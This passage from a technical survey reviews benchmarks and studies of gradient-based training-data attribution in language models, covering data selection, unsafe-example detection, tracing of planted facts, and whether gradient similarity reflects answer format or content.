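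The number of candidates searched also greatly affected the results. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors per fact, as in earlier work, its MRR was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of the failure to a correction that TRAK applies to a whole text instead of to each token, and to the lack of normalisation, neither of which was revealed as a problem by the smaller test.

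### DATE-LM

The DATE-LM benchmark applies the same methods to data selection, safety filtering and fact tracing. Jiao and colleagues compared full gradients by dot product and cosine, and also tested LESS, DataInf and EK-FAC where these were practical. Their baselines were BM25 and the cosine between final-layer hidden states at the last token. They didn't vary the layers used.

#### Choosing training data

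The pretraining experiments started from two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method selected 100,000 texts from a pool of a million, and the model trained on them for another 200 steps. In the fine-tuning experiments, each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instructions to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The pretraining columns below give average accuracy on seven tests. The fine-tuning columns give accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and a set of reasoning problems (BBH).

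| Method | Pretraining, 10,000 steps | Pretraining, 30,000 steps | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 59.5 | **60.2** | 62.5 |
| Hidden states | 47.5 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ (weighted hidden states) | | | **62.4** | 59.6 | **66.9** |
| Gradient cosine | 47.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS, one checkpoint | | | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
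| MATES | **47.8** | 50.1 | | | |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.7 | **50.6** | | | |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much one training step on a text would help, which avoids computing a gradient for every text. The classifier scores texts only on how educational they are.

In pretraining, every method was less than 1.1 points ahead of random selection, and BM25 scored within 0.1 points of gradient cosines. Each method's score comes from the best of four settings for the amount of randomness in its selection, which may inflate the scores slightly. In fine-tuning, both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests. Three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, so most of these gaps are too small to interpret. The clearest gain is RDS+ on MMLU, which scored 1.5 points above the best random run.

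Computing gradients for the million pretraining texts also took far more compute than training on the chosen tenth. The scoring took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, and the training took 1.5 hours. The developer could have trained on the whole pool with about the same amount of compute, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison. Gradient selection makes more sense when the developer can reuse the scores or will train for many epochs on the chosen data.

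#### Finding unsafe training examples

For this task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They used 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as test examples. In a harder version, the training data also contained refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. Random guessing would score about 0.01. The first number in each cell is for the easier version and the second for the harder one.

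| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.67 / 0.50 | **0.76 / 0.60** | **0.99 / 0.59** |
| Gradient dot product | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| LESS | **0.70 / 0.52** | 0.70 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.37 |
| DataInf | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.30 | |
| EK-FAC | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.33 | |

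Hidden states matched or beat gradients in most cases, and beat them by a wide margin on the largest model in the easier version. Cosines did better than dot products here too, which fits the suspicion that gradient length caused some of the failures in Li and colleagues' experiments. But even cosines did not reliably distinguish refusals from unsafe answers. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, scored 0.83 in the easier version and 0.82 in the harder one, so a developer who only wants to remove unsafe data has little reason to use attribution.

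The gradient scores in the table also depend on having example answers written in advance. When the researchers used unsafe answers from Pythia-1B itself as test examples, every gradient method's score fell to 0.007 or less on two of the three sources, which is no better than guessing, and was about 0.1 on the third. This is a serious limitation because an engineer investigating a harmful output would normally start from the model's own answer. Hinterleitner and colleagues similarly found near-chance accuracy with model-generated answers.

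The ranking changed when the researchers removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that a GPT-4o judge gave the worst safety rating.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, including unsafe ones | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Top 30 by hidden states removed | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
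| Top 30 by LESS removed | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |

LESS was much worse at detecting the unsafe examples but gave a safer model on all three. It may have found the unsafe examples that mattered most, but the measurements look too noisy to tell. On JailbreakBench, hidden states detected the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing 30 of their top-ranked examples raised the rate from 60% to 74%. Deleting unsafe data is unlikely to have caused that increase. The researchers averaged over five rounds of answers, but this doesn't remove the randomness of training.

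#### Tracing substituted facts

For fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues planted false answers in the training data so that word overlap would help less. For example, the data contained the claim that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The model then gave Canada as the country where the Italian Pietro Ferrero died. Each method had to trace such answers to the training examples with the same substitution. The researchers used only test examples for which the model consistently gave the false answer.

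The table gives recall in the top 50, then the share of false answers that remained after the researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each substituted name and fine-tuned again. A lower share is better.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 / 18% | 0.24 / 22% | 0.31 / 27% |
| Hidden states | 0.38 / 13% | 0.55 / 28% | **0.63** / 20% |
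| Gradient dot product | 0.47 / 17% | 0.47 / 24% | 0.23 / 33% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.49 / 13% | **0.58 / 10%** | **0.63 / 1%** |
| LESS | **0.50 / 12%** | 0.57 / 15% | 0.49 / 23% |
| DataInf | 0.47 / 16% | 0.48 / 19% | |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 / 16% | 0.49 / 15% | |

Gradients had their best result in the benchmark on the 8-billion-parameter model. Gradient cosines and hidden states had the same recall, but removing the examples found with gradients eliminated nearly all the false answers, while removing those found with hidden states left 20%.

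On the older FTRACE data, BM25 again had by far the highest recall, between 0.78 and 0.87, compared with at most 0.26 for any gradient method. But removing the top ten examples found by LESS made the models forget more facts than removing BM25's top ten. With Llama-3.1-8B, 29% of the answers remained correct after removal with LESS and 39% with BM25. This supports the distinction Chang and colleagues drew between examples that state a fact and examples that affect a prediction. They tested it with an extra training step, whereas this experiment removed examples and retrained the models.

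Neither removal test has a control that removes random examples. Some false answers would probably disappear after any retraining, because the researchers chose test examples on which the original model was perfectly consistent. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

### Invented encyclopaedia articles

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) made word overlap even less useful. Its FakeWiki benchmark has 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles. The researchers continued pretraining nine language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles. They then asked each model short questions about the articles and tested whether a method could find the source of the answer. The difficult distractors are "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the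 answer.

The questions were asked both directly and in four disguised forms, such as inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. On average, the strongest of eleven text-retrieval baselines ranked a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers. A trained ranker reached 52.2%, but it must first be trained on answers whose sources are known.

None of the methods tested on FakeWiki compares per-example gradients, so there is no evidence yet from this benchmark on how well gradients would do or which layers to use. The closest method was SteerFuse, which reached 42.3%. It adds up the output-layer rows for the answer's tokens, compares the total with the average hidden state of each document, and combines the result with text similarity. The total for the answer corresponds to one part of RISE's semantic error, with the sign reversed. SteerFuse leaves out the part that depends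 on the predicted probabilities, and it uses no prediction errors from the training documents.

Anti-documents would probably also be hard for gradient methods, because an article and its anti-document may differ in only a few of the tokens that contribute to their gradients. Testing single layers on these pairs would show whether some layers are more sensitive than others to the words that state the fact.

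## Format and content in gradient similarity

Two training examples with similar gradients push the model's parameters in similar directions. Their gradients may be similar because the examples require the same knowledge or skill, or because their answers have the same format, such as a single letter. Most benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations, because tests of the same ability tend to share a format. If a multiple-choice chemistry question retrieves other multiple-choice science questions, the reason could be the shared subject or the shared format.

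### The case for content

Xia, Malladi and colleagues claimed that the gradient scores in LESS go beyond surface cues and find training examples that show the reasoning skills a task needs. The best evidence for this kind of claim comes from a different setting, where researchers apply influence functions to pretraining documents.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that the top-ranked documents became more abstractly related to the test example as models grew. For example, the top documents for the shutdown reply discussed earlier shared phrases with it in the smaller model and themes in the larger one. The most abstract matches tended to come from the middle layers.

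The same study found a limit to this abstraction: influence fell to nearly zero when a document had the key phrases in the opposite order from the test example. For instance, "Paris is the capital of France" reverses the phrases in "The capital of France is Paris". The two sentences state the same fact, but each trains the model to predict a different part of it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve simple maths problems by recalling answers or by applying a method learned from many documents. They used EK-FAC on the MLP weights to score 5 million pretraining documents, each 512 tokens long, for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model had 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a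 line and linear equations.

The scores of the 5 million documents were usually positively correlated between two questions that needed the same method with different numbers, but not between most pairs of factual questions. A document that helped with one slope problem therefore tended to help with others, while answers to different factual questions depended on different documents.

The researchers then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question's answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although the sample did contain such answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents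 outside the top 500.

The top-ranked documents often explained the method instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope.

Ruis and colleagues checked whether the reasoning questions had similar scores just because they looked alike. They repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation, but they attributed some of the original correlation to the formatting of the reasoning steps. The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so the models may have relied on rarer documents outside it.

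### The case for format

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated format from content by rewriting the same questions. They used five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, school maths, science and predicting the output of code. They put each benchmark into seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

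- **Binary judgment:** true/false or yes/no.
- **Choice of four options:** labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured text:** an answer in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data.

This produced 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens and compressed it to 16,384 numbers. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

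#### The correction for noise

The average cosine depends on how much the examples within each dataset vary, as well as on what the datasets share. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues assume that each gradient, scaled to length 1, has a part common to its dataset and a part specific to the example:

$$g_i = \sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A + \sqrt{1-c_A}\,\eta_i$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the common direction of dataset $A$, and $\eta_i$ is the individual part, which they treat as independent noise. The average cosine between two different examples from $A$ is then $c_A$. For one example from $A$ and one from $B$, the noise averages out and the expected cosine is $\sqrt{c_A c_B}\,\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)$. Dividing the measured average $\hat c(A,B)$ by the square root therefore recovers the similarity of the two common directions:

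$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}$$

Suppose the average cosine is 0.05 within one dataset, 0.2 within the other and 0.04 between them. The square root of 0.05 × 0.2 is 0.1, so the corrected similarity is 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4, even though the gradients of individual examples are nearly at right angles.

#### Results across tasks and models

Datasets from different benchmarks had a corrected similarity of about 0.4 when their answer formats belonged to the same class. Datasets from the same benchmark but different format classes had a similarity of about zero. The 280 pairs that shared neither a benchmark nor a format class averaged −0.001, with a maximum of 0.03.

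Format mattered more than content in all eight models tested, which came from four families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. This also held for checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training, so the effect isn't specific to models that have learned to follow instructions.

Kim and colleagues left out the embedding and output layers, so shared answer tokens can't explain the result through those two matrices. These tokens still affect the other layers through the error signal. But datasets with answers A–D and datasets with answers 1–4 belong to the same class, so the effect doesn't require identical answers.

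Other measurements also suggest that gradient similarity depends more on format than on content. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared gradients from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 between question-answer data from different datasets, but at most 0.26 between question-answer data and documents from the same dataset. These figures come from batches of text, and batching emphasizes whatever the examples have in common. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama-2-7B and found that similarity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, poorly predicted the similarity of their LoRA gradients.

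#### The formats that LESS selects

Kim and colleagues also examined the data that the LESS researchers released, which consists of the top 5% of about 270,000 candidates for each of three target benchmarks. Each selection contained a disproportionately large share of examples in the target's answer format. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Target | Target's answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Approximate share of the selection |
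|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The most striking figure is the 3.7 for MMLU, but letter answers still make up only about 3% of the selection because they are so rare in the pool. The share of long answers changes more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection.

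This analysis is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because format and content are still mixed in the LESS pool. Examples with letter answers may also test the kind of knowledge MMLU requires. The labels are also approximate. They were assigned by a rule-based program and matched human labels on 27 of 30 examples. Labelling the reasoning examples differently lowers the BBH figure from 2.4 to 1.7.

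### Reconciling the two findings

The experiments for and against the idea that gradient similarity reflects content used different kinds of text. Kim and colleagues used supervised questions with short answers and computed the loss only on the answer. If the answer is a single letter, the gradient comes from one prediction among a few labels, and if it is JSON, much of it is punctuation and field names. Ruis and colleagues used 512-token documents with a loss on every token, and their reasoning answers contained several written steps, so their gradients had much more content to reflect.

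The scores also differed. Kim and colleagues used plain cosine similarity, while both pretraining studies divided by the curvature, which could reduce the effect of format. Suppose one parameter responds mainly to format and has curvature 9, and another responds mainly to content and has curvature 1. The test example's gradient is (3, 1). A candidate that shares only its format has gradient (3, 0), and one that shares only its content has gradient (0, 2).

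| Candidate | Cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | **0.95** | 1 |
| Same content | 0.32 | **2** |

The cosine ranks the candidate with the same format first. The influence function reverses the order, but only if the format direction has high curvature. Nobody has tested this by repeating the seven-format experiment with influence functions. Ruis and colleagues provide indirect support for using curvature. When they removed fine-tuning examples and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more if they chose the examples by EK-FAC than if they chose the same number by gradient similarity.

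The format result also concerns whole datasets more than individual examples. Each average covers 4,096 pairs, of which at most 64 can match a question with itself in another format. The result therefore shows that different maths questions have little in common across formats, but it gives much less evidence about whether one maths question could retrieve its own rewritten version. The individual part of the gradient, which the correction treats as noise, may contain the content needed to trace a single answer. In the paraphrase test by Hinterleitner and colleagues, where all the candidates were prompts with written answers, the full gradient found the original 99% of the time. Gradients can therefore distinguish content among examples with a similar format, even if format determines which broad group scores highest.

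#### When matching the format is useful

Kim and colleagues concede that training data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. But they object to the claim that high gradient similarity means two examples require the same skill.

Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* why format can matter so much to training. They fine-tuned models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on tasks in one of four answer formats and tested them in all four. In an extreme case, where the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, training in a format called raw span raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and by almost nothing in the other three. Across the experiments, training raised accuracy in the format used for training by at least ten points in 70 cases, and in 20 of those less than a fifth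 of the gain carried over to the other formats.

A score that predicts how a training step affects answers in one format should therefore depend heavily on format. This may suit a developer who wants to improve benchmark results, but it can mislead one who wants to teach a skill that works in any format, or to find where a model learned it.

In the same study, choosing data by gradient alignment raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model by 22.8 points, compared with 7.0 for random selection and 25.2 for selection by someone who knew which data was clean. In two formats that the training data didn't include, the corresponding changes were only +6.5, −2.9 and +7.4 points. Gradient selection still beat random selection by about nine points, so its advantage must have come from more than matching the format. But some of it may have come from avoiding corrupted examples, since the pool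 contained many.

Gan and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant sentences around a question, while keeping the correct answer, lowered their gradient score more than giving half the examples wrong answers. A developer who uses gradients to judge data quality could therefore discard correct examples because they contain irrelevant text.

### Whether other layers reduce the effect of format

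None of the studies covered here tested whether choosing different layers makes gradient similarity depend less on answer format. Kim and colleagues used all the layers between the embeddings and the output layer together. Output-layer methods might be even more sensitive to format because they compare prediction errors directly. RISE's lexical channel compares them token by token.

Gan and colleagues measured how the format signal was distributed across layers, using LoRA gradients from the attention output and MLP down projections. The early layers contained 57% of the format component's squared length and 54% of the content component's, so a developer could not remove mainly format by dropping a group of layers. But the output-layer results showed that squared length is a poor predictor of ranking, so some layers could still rank examples more by content.

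The nearest test of layer choice varied the wording of the prompt. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the instructions and layout for each target task, keeping the question and answer the same. For each task, they picked the layer whose gradients were large but changed little between versions:

$$S_l = \hat\mu_l - 0.7\,\hat\sigma_l$$

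Here $\hat\mu_l$ is the average size of layer $l$'s gradients after the Adam correction, and $\hat\sigma_l$ measures how much they vary between versions. Both are standardised across layers. The chosen layers were always near the middle, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

With a single layer, the selections from different versions had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 for Llama and 0.47 for Qwen, compared with 0.48 and 0.40 for LESS. Models trained on the single-layer selections also scored 0.8 and 0.3 points higher on average. However, LESS combined four checkpoints and the single-layer method used one, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also used the same five versions to choose the layer and to measure its stability, which favours their method. Stability alone doesn't make a layer useful,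 since a layer that gave every candidate the same score regardless of wording would be perfectly stable but couldn't distinguish between candidates.

These results fit the earlier finding that the most abstract matches come from the middle layers, but a layer that is stable when the instructions change may still respond strongly to a change from a letter to JSON. One could test this fairly easily by repeating Kim and colleagues' measurements and storing the dot products and lengths for each layer separately. The original measurements took about one GPU-hour for all 35 datasets on a model of around 7 billion parameters.

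Embedding gradients have their own difficulty, because they compare the tokens that two texts share. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used these gradients to study why models state a particular confidence in their answers. They compared training examples that BM25 matched to the question and answer with others it matched to the wording about confidence. In OLMo2-13B, the examples about the question won 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost, while in two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models they won 1.42 and 1.16. The larger model therefore seemed to depend more on wording about confidence, which is the opposite of the trend towards abstraction. However, the BM25 filter would have excluded abstract matches before the gradients could rank them.
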